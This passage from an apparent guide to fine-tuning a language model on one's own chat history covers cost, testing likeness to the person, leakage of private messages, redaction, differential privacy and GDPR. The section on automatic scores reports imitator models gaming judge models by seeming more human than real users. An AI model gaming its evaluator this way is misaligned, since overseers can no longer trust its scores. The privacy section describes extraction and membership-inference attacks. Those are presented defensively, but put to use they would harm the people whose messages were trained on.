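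A rented machine left running can cost more than all the training. Leaving one on from 6 p.m. on Friday to 9 a.m. on Monday adds 63 hours, which at Runpod's prices costs $56 for an RTX 4090 or $277 for an H100. Ian's script reduces this risk by offering to delete the machine as soon as the script has uploaded the finished model. People who start their machines by hand can reduce it with a spending limit or an automatic shutdown.

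Storage charges continue after the machine stops. Runpod charges $0.10 per gigabyte a month for a disk attached to a running machine and $0.20 when the machine is off. The original 8B model and three merged copies, one from each epoch, take up 64 GB, so leaving them on a stopped machine costs about $13 a month. The adapter contains everything the run added, and a home computer can store it for free.

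None of these bills includes the owner's work. Exporting the chats, correcting names, removing private conversations and reading sample replies could easily take 20 hours. At $20 an hour, that would be worth $400, or as much as 150 training runs. A second run a year later should take much less work, because the scripts and settings already exist and only the new messages need checking.

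## Testing whether the model sounds like the person

After a few training runs, the owner has several adapters and needs to test whether any of them writes like the person. Unless one does so better than a commercial model prompted with sample messages, the training was unnecessary. In a trial at Princeton, Shi and colleagues found that fine-tuning on a large archive had a clear advantage over prompting. Some of the smaller effects they report could be due to chance, and chance is an even bigger problem in a home test with a few friends.

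### Three-minute chats with a friend or a model

Shi and colleagues built imitations of 12 people and recruited 114 testers who knew them. In each three-minute chat, a tester talked to a hidden partner, who was either the real person or a model. Each chat started from one of 120 prompts. Some needed little personal knowledge, such as whether pineapple belongs on pizza, and others asked about things like a favourite holiday. The tester then rated the partner from 1 (definitely AI) to 7 (definitely human), gave a reason and learned the truth before the next chat. The software delayed the models' replies to match the real person's typing speed.

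The commercial models received a sample chat and the same memory system as most of the tuned versions of Llama 3.1 8B.

| Partner | Passed as the person | Standard error (points) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, prompted, with memory | 5.41% | 2.15 |
| o1, prompted, with memory | 12.50% | 3.38 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, prompted, with memory | 25.00% | 3.95 |
| Llama, 500 examples, with memory | 25.43% | 4.48 |
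| Llama, 4,000 examples, with memory | 35.14% | 4.53 |
| Llama, about 13,000 examples, no memory | 42.11% | 4.62 |
| Llama, about 13,000 examples, simple retrieval | 40.81% | 6.79 |
| Llama, about 13,000 examples, with memory | 44.44% | 4.78 |
| The real person | 70.53% | 2.70 |

Testers took the real person for an AI in almost 30% of chats, so a perfect imitation would pass about 70% of the time.

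The standard error of a percentage is how much luck would typically shift it if someone repeated the trial. For the difference between two percentages, it is √(a² + b²), where a and b are their separate standard errors. A difference of less than about twice its standard error could easily be luck.

| Comparison | Difference (points) | Standard error | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real person and best tuned model | 26.1 | 5.5 | Clear |
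| Best tuned model and Claude | 19.4 | 6.2 | Clear |
| 4,000 examples and Claude | 10.1 | 6.0 | Uncertain |
| Memory system and no memory | 2.3 | 6.6 | No measurable gain |
| 500 examples and Claude | 0.4 | 6.0 | No measurable gain |

Models tuned on only 500 examples and the best prompted models differ in pass rate by less than half a point, which is too little to support Shi and colleagues' claim that the tuned models could exceed the prompted ones. The pass rates also don't show that the memory system made passing more likely, or that it worked better than simple retrieval.

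The real uncertainty is somewhat larger than these errors, which are calculated as if every chat were independent. There were only 12 people to imitate, and the same testers judged several chats each. Some of the published chat counts also don't match the percentages. For example, a pass rate of 42.11% with an error of 4.62 fits 48 passes in 114 chats, but the published count for that version is 93. The two clear results hold despite these problems.

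The choice of testers matters too. Most were computer science students in their early twenties, who may be better than average at spotting AI. Testers who often texted the person were harder to fool, while even friends and siblings struggled if they seldom texted them. Guo and colleagues saw a larger effect when they showed written replies to two groups. Five strangers, who had only a basic profile of the volunteer, preferred the replies of an untuned model with a memory to the volunteer's real ones. Seven acquaintances picked the real replies most often. A model that convinces strangers may still fail to convince the people who will receive its messages.

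### Do newer commercial models close the gap?

The commercial models in the Princeton trial all date from 2024. *Learning User Simulators with Turing Rewards* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared newer ones with versions of Qwen3-8B trained to imitate many different users. The prompt contained each user's earlier messages and a short description of the user. The material came from Reddit discussions and people's chats with AI assistants. A judge model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, rated how well each imitation passed for the user's real message. GPT-5 and Qwen3.5-397B, which is about 50 times the size of Qwen3-8B, wrote wordy, cautious replies like an assistant's and did little better than the untuned 8B model.

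The version that beat them had an extra stage of training, in which another large model rewarded it for replies that passed as the user's. Few home projects will include that stage. Wang and colleagues also asked 360 people who did not know the users to pick the real message from a pair. These judges chose the ordinary fine-tuned model's reply in 49% of the assistant chats and 41% of the Reddit discussions. With the extra training, the figures rose to 57% and 50%. The human judges did not see GPT-5's replies, so the comparison with GPT-5 depends on the judge model alone.

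*HyperStyler* (2026) tested an even newer model, GPT-5.4, on rewriting text in a particular author's style. Human raters judged whether the rewrite or the original was closer to that author's style. They chose the rewrite 47% of the time when it came from GPT-5.4 and 61% of the time when it came from HyperStyler, a system built for this task. Of two other specialised systems, TinyStyler also scored higher than GPT-5.4, at 59%, but ParaGuide scored lower, at 44%.

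Adding more samples to the prompt does not seem to solve the problem. In *Weightless Fine-Tuning*, imitation was best with five excerpts per author and did not improve with up to 20. *Catch Me If You Can?* also found little benefit from more examples, and the models had more trouble with informal blogs and forum posts than with news and email. In Marquardt and Brule's tests, small commercial models did not reliably keep to a conversational tone when instructed to, but did after fine-tuning.

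Fine-tuning can also greatly improve a large commercial model. *Can Good Writing Be Generative?* compared imitations of literary authors by AI and by trained human writers. Expert judges preferred the human's version for style in 72% of comparisons when the AI had only examples in its prompt, but in only 19% after the AI was fine-tuned. Books provide far more polished text than a chat archive does, so a personal model may not improve as much.

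Given these results, fine-tuning probably still has an advantage in style. However, none of them comes from live chats judged by friends, as in the Princeton trial, with a recent commercial model that can search the whole archive. GPT-5.4 is the newest commercial model tested, and stronger ones have appeared since, so an owner deciding between the two approaches should include a current one in the test.

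### What fine-tuning teaches

In *REALTALK*, Lee, Maharana and colleagues (2025) measured which parts of a person's behaviour a model picks up. They recruited ten people, who chatted in pairs for about three weeks, each with two partners. For each person, they trained a model on one conversation and tested it on the other by having it write the person's next message. Other models then classified the real and generated messages.

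| Measure | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement on whether the person reflects on their own thoughts or feelings | 62% | 77% |
| Agreement on whether the person asks a follow-up or clarifying question | 40% | 62% |
| Agreement on positive, negative or neutral tone | 53% | 59% |
| Agreement on emotion | 43% | 46% |
| Average gap in empathy, on a scale of 0 to 6 | 1.80 | 1.24 |
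| Overlap in wording, from 0 to 1 | 0.14 | 0.14 |
| Similarity of meaning | 0.76 | 0.78 |

The last two rows show no statistically significant change. The model became better at predicting how the person would respond but not what they would say. The test conversation was with a different partner, so the model had learned conversational habits that the person carried from one chat to another, such as asking questions and showing sympathy. Lee and colleagues did not measure spelling, punctuation or slang.

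The content of a reply is hard to predict, however much the model is trained. If Tom asks Dana, the archive owner in the earlier examples, how her day was, the answer depends on events that aren't in the model's training data or prompt. It also depends on her mood, and she might answer "long" or "fine, you?" A model could therefore write a believable reply that shares no words with the one she sent.

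### Invented facts and sudden changes of subject

A model that has learned the style of an answer but not the facts often invents them. In one of the Princeton chats, a tester asked about the person's first expensive purchase. The tuned model, which had no memory system, generated a reply about a 4K camera, used mainly to photograph friends and later sold for lack of time. The tester could not remember the person being interested in photography but still gave a rating of 6 out of 7 because the messages sounded right.

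Good style can even hide a contradiction. When asked which class it used to skip, another version wrote that the number of classes it had skipped was "insane", then that it hadn't skipped any, only homework. The tester rated this answer 7. Such contradictions may be harmless in casual conversation, but a friend who asks whether Dana is free on Saturday will act on the answer.

Tuned models can also produce replies that give no opinion. Guo and colleagues asked whether their volunteer preferred big or small cities. The volunteer chose big cities because of the people you meet there. The tuned model's reply was that it was a tough question and both had their appeal, followed by a question back to the other person. With a memory added, the model's answer was that small cities were too slow, and the judges ranked that reply much higher.

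The tuned models changed the subject suddenly more often than the prompted ones, which instead sounded too enthusiastic. Claude copied abbreviations and casual phrasing well, but one tester recognised it because the person it was imitating never sounded so keen. Testers could identify both kinds of model by asking about current events or their chat partner's surroundings. Asking "Are you AI?" did not work because the models stayed in character.

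Retrieval can supply some of the missing facts. Shi and colleagues found that ordinary searches often returned disconnected or outdated memories, so they arranged the memories in three levels. A language model first turned conversations into short notes. It then combined related notes into larger memories, such as one about a quiz tournament, and summarised those under headings such as "competitive quiz bowl participation (2018-2020)". During a chat, a second model reads all the headings, opens the relevant ones and passes up to seven memories to the tuned model. This adds several model calls before each reply, although the system reuses its last results if they still fit.

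The memory system was rated 0.67 points higher on personal topics and 0.29 points lower on general ones, but both differences could be due to chance, since their standard errors are 0.40 and 0.32. However, Shi and colleagues noticed that small models were especially prone to bringing up irrelevant memories. Mentioning Dana's cousin's 2019 wedding in reply to a question about pizza, for example, is worse than using no memory.

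A minimum similarity score can prevent some of this by letting the search return nothing when nothing fits. Guo and colleagues set such a minimum and removed near-duplicates. They also found that a longer searchable history helped until it reached about eight years, when the benefit levelled off. They measured this only by overlap in wording, so human judges might see the benefit level off at a different point.

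Summaries lose details. Lee and colleagues asked GPT-4o questions that required combining facts from several days of a conversation. It answered 52% of them correctly when given the full text and 27% when given only a list of key events. A memory system should therefore keep a link from each summary to the original messages.

### A test to run at home

An owner can start with the loss on the held-out months, since it costs almost nothing and needs no volunteers. The software should calculate the loss only on the owner's replies, and do the same with the untuned model for comparison. Gandhi, Bhatia and Goodman (2026), in *Learning to Simulate Human Dialogue*, found that this measure and human judgments improved together when they fine-tuned a 3B model on everyday dialogues. The average log-probability of the real next line rose from −3.56 to −1.72, which means the typical probability per token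 rose from 3% to 18%. Judges choosing between the model's line and the real one picked the model's 47% of the time, up from 37%.

Loss is an average per token, so it can't be compared directly between models with different tokenizers. Multiplying each model's loss by its number of tokens and dividing by the number of characters gives a loss per character, which can be compared. For example, if the held-out replies contain 4,000 characters, a loss of 2.0 over 1,000 tokens for Model A is 0.50 per character, and a loss of 1.8 over 1,200 tokens for Model B is 0.54 per character. Model A therefore predicts the text better, even though its loss per token is higher.

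It also helps to measure the loss on a friend's replies. If the loss falls as much on Tom's messages as on Dana's, the model may have learned how people text in general and little that is specific to Dana.

The next step is a blind comparison by friends. It is safer to write new messages of the kind friends send, half about everyday matters and half about opinions, than to use real exchanges from the held-out months. Real replies are the most natural material, but a friend may remember a recent exchange, and Dana can't show Tom what she wrote to her boss. Dana answers each new message as she would on her phone, and the models answer the same messages. She should use the first reply each model gives, because picking the best of several would make the model look better than it is.

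Friends can compare Dana's reply with a model's to find out how close the model is, or compare two models' replies to find out which to keep. They should see the two replies in random order and answer the question "Which one did Dana write?" Asking which is better measures quality instead of resemblance to Dana. *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (2025) found that experts' ratings of quality and of faithfulness to an author's style had a correlation of 0.64 for prompted models but only 0.39 for fine-tuned models.

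A live chat is more realistic but takes longer and produces less data. Wellyanto and colleagues used a chat game in which a friend talks to the real person and an imitator at the same time and has to say which is which. When the imitator was also human, friends identified the right person in 17 of 30 rounds, which is not measurably better than guessing. Those who guessed wrong were still 72% confident on average. When the lead author played against his own AI imitation, friends identified him in 13 of 20 rounds, which could also be luck. Fooling one friend in one chat is therefore very weak evidence that a model sounds like the person.

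Authorship-recognition software can test the likeness without relying on friends' judgement. The owner trains a classifier to tell Dana's messages from her friends', then runs it on real messages it has not seen and on the model's output. If it attributes 85% of Dana's real messages to her but only 60% of the model's, the model is 25 percentage points short of the standard set by her real messages.

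Authorship classifiers work poorly on single messages. Those in *Catch Me If You Can?* could tell whether two human-written passages had the same author with 88–91% accuracy, but the passages were typically hundreds of words long. Messages in the human rounds of Wellyanto and colleagues' game averaged seven words, so a 300-word passage would need about 43 of them. Classifiers may also give exaggerated imitations high scores, since a model that writes Dana's "soz" in every message provides plenty of evidence that Dana is the author. Friends noticed this kind of overuse in Wellyanto and colleagues' system. Comparing the number of emojis, the number of favourite words and the average message length in real and generated replies will reveal it.

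If the owner also wants the model to follow instructions, the last check is whether it can still do other things. A dozen requests will reveal serious damage. To detect smaller losses, the owner needs about 50 requests with clear right answers, and should count only those that either the tuned or the untuned model passes and the other fails. Suppose the tuned model fails ten requests that the untuned model passes, and passes two that the untuned model fails. If the models were equally good, the chance of a split at least that uneven would be about 4%.

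### How many comparisons are enough

Suppose Dana wants to know whether her tuned model is better than a commercial model with sample messages in its prompt. She prepares 100 pairs of replies, one from each model, and asks five friends to judge 20 different pairs each. At half a minute per pair, this takes each friend ten minutes.

The tuned model wins 58 of the 100. If friends had no preference, a split at least as uneven as 58 to 42 would still occur about 13% of the time. The result is inconclusive by the usual standard of 5%, which would have required at least 61 wins.

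| Comparisons | Wins needed | Share |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9 | 90% |
| 20 | 15 | 75% |
| 50 | 33 | 66% |
| 100 | 61 | 61% |
| 200 | 115 | 57.5% |
| 400 | 221 | 55% |

These are the smallest results that count as evidence, but she needs more comparisons to be likely to detect a real difference. If friends would prefer the tuned model 70% of the time, about 50 comparisons give an 80% chance of detecting that preference. If they would prefer it 60% of the time, she needs about 200 for the same chance.

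Dana should choose the number in advance. If she checks after every few answers and stops as soon as one model is far enough ahead, she will often declare a winner when there is no difference. She should also use new pairs for each friend where possible, because she learns less from five opinions on one odd reply than from five opinions on different replies. In Wang and colleagues' human test, six people judged each of 100 items. The width of the resulting margins suggests that these 600 judgments gave about as much information as 260 to 460 independent ones.

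Direct comparisons are much more efficient than asking whether each chat partner seems human. Researchers would need about 7,000 chats with each version to detect a real difference of 2.3 points between two pass rates, like the one between the Princeton models with and without the memory system. Detecting a ten-point difference, such as 25% against 35%, would take more than 300 chats with each. Friends won't do that many, so a home test can only find large differences. If a fair test with 100 pairs finds no winner, Dana may as well choose the model that is cheaper or more private.

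### Where automatic scores mislead

Another language model can judge thousands of replies overnight, but its scores can be badly misleading. Gandhi and colleagues trained a model to score well with a 3B judge, which rated how closely each reply matched the meaning of the real one and whether it covered the same information. The scores rose throughout training, but the real replies became less likely under the trained model, and human judges never chose its replies over the real ones. It had learned to write long, agreeable messages full of unnecessary detail. Gandhi and colleagues had also tried having the judge score style, but dropped this because its scores agreed poorly with people's.

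A stronger judge can do better. In most of Wang and colleagues' tests, Claude Sonnet 4.6 identified the real message at least as well as the human judges did, but those judges were strangers to the users, and friends might have done better. Wang and colleagues also had to limit the reward in training, because early versions of their model learned to seem more human to the judge than the real users did. An owner who only uses a judge to compare a few finished models runs less risk of this, but picking the best of many versions by the judge's score can have a similar, smaller effect. Judge models may also rate their own output too highly, so a model should not judge a comparison that includes its own output.

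A simpler flaw of scores based on matching words is that they can favor a reply that sounds less like the person. Suppose Dana's real reply was "soz running late". "I am running late" shares two words with it and scores 0.57 on ROUGE-1, a common measure of overlap. "soz stuck on train" sounds more like her but shares only one word and scores 0.29. In Guo and colleagues' results, the untuned model with a memory covered more of the words in the real replies than any tuned version did, yet acquaintances preferred the tuned ones.

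"Personalization" benchmarks often measure something other than whether a model sounds like the person. *Personalize Your LLM* (Zhang, Adila and colleagues, 2025) reports an average improvement of 40% over other personalization methods on LaMP, a widely used benchmark. The three tasks it used were tagging films, predicting star ratings and rewording tweets. Only the last involves writing, and it is scored by word overlap. *A Personalized Conversational Benchmark* (Li, Cai and colleagues, 2025) reports a 198% gain in predicting the sentiment of Reddit comments when models can see the user's earlier conversations. Its "sentiment" label depends on whether other users' votes put a comment above a threshold, so it measures popularity. Its writing task scores comments by overlap in wording and similarity of meaning, and fine-tuning improved neither of these measurably in Lee and colleagues' experiment.

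Another drawback of a commercial judge is that the owner has to send it real messages as examples of how they write, so those messages leave the owner's computer even if the training took place at home.

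## Keeping private messages from leaking

Private messages can leak when a user gets the finished model to repeat them or when someone with access to the training machine copies them. Removing passwords, phone numbers and similar details before training protects against both.

A model memorises secrets the same way it learns style. Training makes "4417" more likely after "what's the door code", just as it makes "soz" more likely after a message from Tom. But "soz" appears in hundreds of Dana's replies, and the code in perhaps one or two. Researchers have tested how often a model retains such rare details.

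### Measuring memorization

One method is to plant invented secrets, called canaries, in the training data. Schwarzschild, Thakkar and colleagues (2026), in *Unmasking the Secret Code*, planted four-digit codes. After training, they had the model score all 10,000 possible codes and noted the rank r of the planted one. Its exposure is

log₂ 10,000 − log₂ r.

A code ranked first has an exposure of 13.3, and one ranked 100th has 6.6. An unmemorised code might rank 5,000th, which gives an exposure of 1. Exposure can reveal memorisation too weak to show up in a conversation. An owner can run the same test by adding a few invented locker codes to the training examples.

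Another method is to give the model the real text that came before a private detail and see whether it produces that detail. *On the Effectiveness of Membership Inference in Targeted Data Extraction* (2025) did this with emails from the collapsed energy company Enron. Two small models trained for three epochs with rank-16 LoRA on all seven matrices in each layer, close to the recipe given earlier. The data included 2,000 different emails with phone numbers, and some of these emails appeared more than once. The table shows the share of phone numbers each model completed correctly, by the number of copies of the email in the data.

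| Model | One copy | Two copies | Three copies | Four copies | Five copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 33.5% | 37.6% | 68.0% | 65.2% | 73.6% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 44.8% | 60.8% | 87.6% | 90.0% | 94.4% |

The Enron emails have been public for two decades, so the models' pretraining data may have included some of these numbers. An owner can check for this by giving the untuned model the same prompts.

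A membership test asks whether a particular text was in the training data. *Powerful Training-Free Membership Inference Against Fine-Tuned Autoregressive Language Models* (Ilić, Stanojević and Cvejoski, 2026) examines the tokens that a tuned model predicts wrongly. If the text was in the data, training usually raises the probability of the correct token even in these cases. The paper's score divides the total increase at these tokens, compared with the original model, by the total decrease. The tester must already have the text, so the test reveals less than extraction does, but it could help confirm that a leaked message is genuine.

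Ilić and colleagues mostly used passages of 128 tokens, about as long as eight text messages. When they allowed other lengths, false alarms tended to occur on short texts, so the test is probably less reliable for a single message.

### LoRA, epochs and repetition

LoRA memorises less than full fine-tuning. Ilić and colleagues trained three models both ways on news articles. They then used a test to identify the training texts, set to wrongly flag 1% of texts from outside the training data. At that setting, random guessing would catch 1% of the training texts.

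| Model | Training texts detected, full fine-tuning | Training texts detected, LoRA |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 (124M) | 82.6% | 1.5% |
| GPT-2-XL (1.5B) | 98.6% | 7.7% |
| Llama 2 7B | 99.0% | 17.6% |

LoRA's advantage shrinks as the model grows and also depends on the text. On a set of shorter news items, the test detected 46.7% of the texts used to tune Llama with LoRA.

Wang and Li (2025), in *Leaner Training, Lower Leakage*, got an even better result for LoRA. They repeated each training text up to 20 times and then let the models write freely. Over half the output of a fully tuned GPT-2 paraphrased training text, while the LoRA version copied almost nothing. Unlike the phone-number experiment, this one gave the models no real text to continue, which may be why the results seem to conflict. A stranger chatting with Dana's model would also lack that text, but a former partner who still has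 the conversation could supply the exact words that came before a secret.

More epochs increase memorization. Ilić and colleagues detected 54.1% of a fully tuned GPT-2-XL's training texts after one epoch and 90.2% after three. *SOFT* (2025) also found significant leakage after a single epoch of full fine-tuning.

The order of the examples also matters. In one of Schwarzschild and colleagues' experiments, which used a constant learning rate, moving a code's eight appearances from the start of training to the end improved its typical rank from about 1,000th to about 90th. In another, where the learning rate fell during training, codes that appeared late left the weakest traces. Shuffling the examples keeps the newest messages from all landing at the end.

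Schwarzschild and colleagues found that a model memorizes a code more readily when it appears only in the reply. Typical exposure then reached the maximum within 16 appearances. When the code was also in the prompt, the model learned to copy it, and exposure stayed below 1.2 even after 64 appearances. If Tom asks "is it 4417?" and Dana answers "yes, 4417", the model can copy the number from his message, but if he asks for the code and she supplies it, the model has to store it. The details most at risk are therefore those that appear only in Dana's replies.

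Tom's own messages are less exposed because, with loss masking, the model isn't trained to write them. Szep, Marin Ruiz and colleagues (2026), in *Unintended Memorization of Sensitive Information in Fine-Tuned Language Models*, studied names that appeared only in the masked part of 26,306 German hospital records. They trained a 1B Llama model with QLoRA and prompted it with the 50 tokens before each name. It completed one name correctly, the same as before training. When the prompt also included the name's first letter, correct completions rose from 25 before training to 91 after, but each count covered only 15 different names. Masking does not help when Dana's reply repeats what Tom told her, as in "so sorry about the biopsy".

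### Removing private details before training

Software can find phone numbers and email addresses by their format, but names have no fixed format. In *Redacting Personal Data* (2026), pattern matching caught 88.9% of the personal details in a test based on CVs but missed every name it had not been given in advance. Presidio, the free Microsoft tool that WeClone uses, caught every one. The fastest method that also caught everything took 13.5 milliseconds per text, which would be about 16 minutes for the 72,652 messages that Guo and colleagues used.

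Personal details are harder to remove from chats than from CVs. *Utility-Preserving De-Identification for Math Tutoring* (2026) checked tutoring conversations that a company had redacted with a system based on Presidio. The system had missed 159 names, and in 65% of the messages it altered, it had redacted something that wasn't personal. *RedactionBench* (2026) tested many redaction models on realistic documents, and the best scored only 0.58. Similar measures have a maximum of 1.

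A larger model masks personal information more accurately but takes much longer. In *A Comparative Study of Light-weight Language Models for PII Masking* (2025), a tuned 7B model reached 87.6% accuracy on real Discord messages and took 15.6 seconds per message, while a smaller model reached 78.8% in 1.5 seconds. Processing 72,652 messages one at a time would take 13 days with the larger model and 30 hours with the smaller one, though batching would shorten both. OpenAI also offers Privacy Filter, a small open-weight model that replaces names, addresses and phone numbers with labels. The owner can run it on a home computer, so the uncleaned messages don't have to leave that machine.

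WeClone's default list of details to remove doesn't include people's names or passwords. Its blocklist can also miss a password, because it removes only the sentence that contains the blocked word. If Tom writes "what's the wifi password" and Dana answers "bluekettle77", blocking "password" deletes the question and leaves the answer. It is safer to search for words such as "password", "code" and "PIN" and delete each matching message along with the next few. Even if this deletes 200 of 13,000 replies, it removes only 1.5% of the training data.

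Deleting every message that contains a name would remove many ordinary messages. The owner can instead give each friend one invented name and use it to replace their real name and nicknames throughout, with the phone's contacts as a starting list. If the software inserts "[name]" instead, the model may learn to write "[name]" in its replies.

### Reducing memorization during training

Deduplication means keeping only one copy of a repeated text. In a chat archive, the main targets are addresses, account numbers and standard explanations that Dana sent to several people. Repeated short replies such as "ye" can stay because they are harmless and part of her style. In the Enron experiment, going from five copies to one roughly halved the share of numbers that leaked, but a third or more still did, so deduplication can't replace removing private details.

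Training for fewer epochs saves money and reduces memorization, but with a small dataset the model needs several passes to learn the style. A reasonable compromise is to keep the earliest saved adapter whose output friends can't distinguish from that of later ones. Wang and Li also found that some dropout reduced similarity to the training text with little loss of quality, while raising alpha relative to the rank tended to increase similarity.

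Borkar, Jagielski and colleagues (2025) found in *Privacy Ripple Effects from Adding or Removing Personal Information* that adding email addresses to the training data could increase the extraction of others by up to 7.5 times, and that removing some could make others extractable. So if Dana retrains without one friend's messages, she should repeat the leak tests for everyone else's.

Segal, Elovici and Shabtai (2026), in *Provably Protecting Fine-Tuned LLMs from Training Data Extraction while Preserving Utility*, split the data in half and trained a model on each part. For each token, their method keeps only the ten largest changes each model has made to the original model's scores, then uses the lower of the two models' values for every candidate. A number that only one model has memorised therefore gets a low combined score. An ordinary model trained for 50 epochs to encourage memorisation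 revealed 73% of ten-digit ID numbers in full. The combined model revealed less than 0.1%, with no loss of accuracy on new text. However, the method has to run three models for each token, and every copy of a secret has to be in the same half of the data, which is hard to arrange when someone has sent their address to a dozen friends.

### Differential privacy

Differentially private training is the only common defence with a mathematical guarantee that covers every training example. It limits how much any single example can affect the finished model. Let D and D′ be two datasets that differ by one example, and let S be any set of possible trained models. The guarantee is

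P(training on D gives a model in S) ≤ e^ε × P(training on D′ gives a model in S) + δ.

A smaller ε (epsilon) gives stronger protection, and δ (delta) is a tiny allowance for failure, such as 0.00001. At ε = 2, including an example in training can make any outcome at most about 7.4 times as likely, leaving aside δ. A membership test that wrongly flags 1% of outside texts could then detect at most 7.4% of training texts. At ε = 6, the multiplier is 403 and the limit on detection is 99.75%, so the guarantee alone rules out almost nothing, although real attacks usually detect far fewer training texts than the limit allows.

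Differential privacy's guarantee covers one training example, but a secret may appear in several. If it appears in k examples, its effective ε is k times the nominal value. Splitting conversations into one example per reply makes this worse because each example repeats the earlier messages. With a nominal ε of 6, a message that appears in 15 examples has an effective ε of 90, which is no protection in theory. Training on whole conversations avoids this repetition.

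To guarantee differential privacy, the software shortens any example's gradient that exceeds a set length, sums the gradients in the batch and adds random noise. The amount of noise does not depend on the batch size, so a batch of 512 has one sixty-fourth as much noise per example as a batch of 8. But an archive of 4,000 examples contains fewer than eight batches of 512, so differential privacy suits large datasets much better than personal ones.

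Szep and colleagues measured how much quality a 1B model lost on three tasks at ε = 6. They used an F1 score for the pathology reports, a similarity score for the discharge summaries and accuracy for the financial texts.

| Task | Documents | Untuned | Ordinary fine-tuning | Private fine-tuning | Improvement kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extracting facts from pathology reports | 2,553 | 0.289 | 0.862 | 0.551 | 46% |
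| Writing follow-up plans from discharge summaries | 26,306 | 0.523 | 0.715 | 0.699 | 92% |
| Classifying financial texts | About 30,000 | 0.121 | 0.872 | 0.748 | 84% |

The loss was largest on the smallest dataset, which is the closest to a personal archive, though the tasks differ in more than size. Private training can also take much longer. *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* (2026) reports about 24 hours on an A100 per model, or $47 at the median rental price.

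Szep and colleagues measured moderate protection from private training. Over several runs on the discharge summaries, it reduced the 1B model's correct name completions, with the first letter given, from 46 to 27. It made no difference in an 8B model, where another method worked better. After ordinary fine-tuning, they trained the model to prefer text with the personal details masked, and completions fell from 48 to 3, while the quality score fell from 0.739 to 0.701. However, the untuned 8B model completed 83 names, so many completions must be guesses at common names. A model trained to avoid names altogether would also poorly imitate someone who greets friends by name.

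For a few thousand messages, it is better to carefully remove sensitive text and keep the model private than to use differential privacy. Differential privacy makes more sense for a company that trains one model on many customers' messages.

### The other people in the chats

People who never agreed to the project wrote about half the messages in a typical archive. Shi and colleagues obtained explicit permission from both sides of every conversation and excluded the messages of anyone who did not consent. The people being imitated decided which of the model's outputs others could see, and they ran the processing scripts themselves, so the researchers never saw the raw messages. WeClone also tells users to get permission from the people concerned.

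The archive Wellyanto and colleagues used had 2,949 correspondents, too many to realistically ask for consent. A few friends and relatives usually account for most of the messages, so Dana could ask only her ten most frequent correspondents and leave out everyone else's messages. She should tell them what the model is for, who will use it and where it will run. Tom might agree to a private drafting tool but object to a chatbot that all their friends can question.

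If Tom changes his mind, deleting his messages from the archive does not remove them from the adapter. Dana has to delete the adapter and train a new one without his chats, which costs a few dollars. If the system uses retrieval, she must also remove his messages from the searchable archive, because retrieval can return them word for word.

### Where the exemption for private use ends

Article 2(2)(c) of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) exempts individuals engaged in a "purely personal or household activity". Recital 18, in the law's introduction, gives correspondence as an example and says the activity must have no connection to professional or commercial work. Training a model on one's own chats for private use fits this description well. The UK version has a similar exemption.

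The household exemption does not cover putting personal data on the internet for an indefinite number of people. The EU's Court of Justice ruled this in *Lindqvist* (2003), a case about a Swedish church volunteer whose web page about her colleagues mentioned that one had injured her foot. In *Ryneš* (2014), the court added that the exemption must be read narrowly and did not cover a home security camera that also filmed the street. Both cases concerned an earlier law with an almost identical exemption.

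The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national regulators, says in Opinion 28/2024 that a model trained on personal data is anonymous only if the likelihood of extracting that data is insignificant. The Enron results suggest that an ordinary adapter trained on uncleaned chats might not meet that standard.

People have posted adapters trained on private chats to public model-sharing sites. Anyone who downloads one can test it without limit, and the original model needed for the most effective membership tests is also public. Deleting the page later does not remove copies that people have already downloaded. Some training tools can upload the finished adapter automatically, so it helps to check that this option is off or that the destination is private.

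Using the model for work also ends the exemption. A freelancer whose model answers clients needs a legal basis for using the clients' messages, such as consent or a legitimate interest that outweighs the clients' interests. The GDPR also requires the freelancer to tell people how their messages are used and to respond to requests for access or deletion. Messages about health, religion, politics or sexuality have extra protection under Article 9, and using them often requires explicit consent. For workplace messages like those Lazerowitz used, the employer normally has legal duties too.

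The United States has no equivalent general federal privacy law. California's main privacy law covers businesses that meet certain thresholds, so it does not normally apply to hobbyists. Other obligations, such as confidentiality agreements, can still apply to private use anywhere.

### Who can read the messages during training

| Where training takes place | Who could read the messages | Main protection |
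|---|---|---|
| Home computer | Other users of the computer, or malware | Passwords and disk encryption |
| Marketplace machine | The stranger who owns it | The marketplace's rules |
| Certified data centre | Staff with administrator access | Contracts, access controls and outside audits |
| Managed service | The provider's systems and authorised staff | Terms on storage, deletion and reuse |

The owner of a marketplace machine controls the hardware and usually the operating system, so they could copy the disk or read the memory while the job runs. Encrypting the files beforehand does not prevent this, because the machine has to decrypt them for training. The customer also cannot verify that nobody kept a copy.

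A certificate such as ISO 27001 or SOC 2 means outside auditors have examined the provider's security procedures. Staff may still be technically able to read the data, and a court may order the provider to hand it over. Some data-centre processors, including the H100, offer confidential computing, which encrypts data in memory and lets the customer check the machine's set-up remotely. Consumer cards such as the RTX 4090 lack it. Using Runpod's Secure Cloud instead of a machine owned by an outside host keeps ten years of messages off a stranger's computer and adds only $2.75 to the price of five hours on an RTX 4090.

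A managed service receives the training examples in readable form and often stores them along with the adapter. Before uploading, the customer should check how long the company keeps the files, whether it may train its own models on them, and whether deleting a job also deletes its data. The GDPR's household exemption covers only the individual. Under Recital 18, companies that provide the means for personal or household processing still have to comply.

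Wherever the training takes place, the owner can clean the chat history on their own computer and upload only the finished examples. The original export, with its phone numbers, photos and excluded conversations, never needs to leave that computer.

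## Running the tuned model at home

Training produces an adapter of about 42 MB, which works only with the original model. To chat with the tuned model, the owner loads both into a program that generates text, either separately or combined into one file. Running the model takes much less memory than training it, so a laptop, a recent phone or a $77.50 Raspberry Pi can run a small one.

### From adapter to chatbot

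Most home users run models with llama.cpp, a free program that works on ordinary processors as well as graphics cards. Its file format, GGUF, stores the weights, tokenizer and chat format in a single file. Ollama, another free program, uses the same files and is easier to set up.

The owner first merges the adapter by adding its correction, BA, to the original 16-bit weights. *Small yet Assistive* (2026), a project that tuned a model to describe scenes for people with low vision, did this in about three minutes on an ordinary processor. That model took up only 783 MB, so an 8B model of 16 GB will take longer. The next steps are to convert the merged model to GGUF, quantize it and start a server:

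```
python3 convert_hf_to_gguf.py ./dana-merged --outfile dana-f16.gguf --outtype f16
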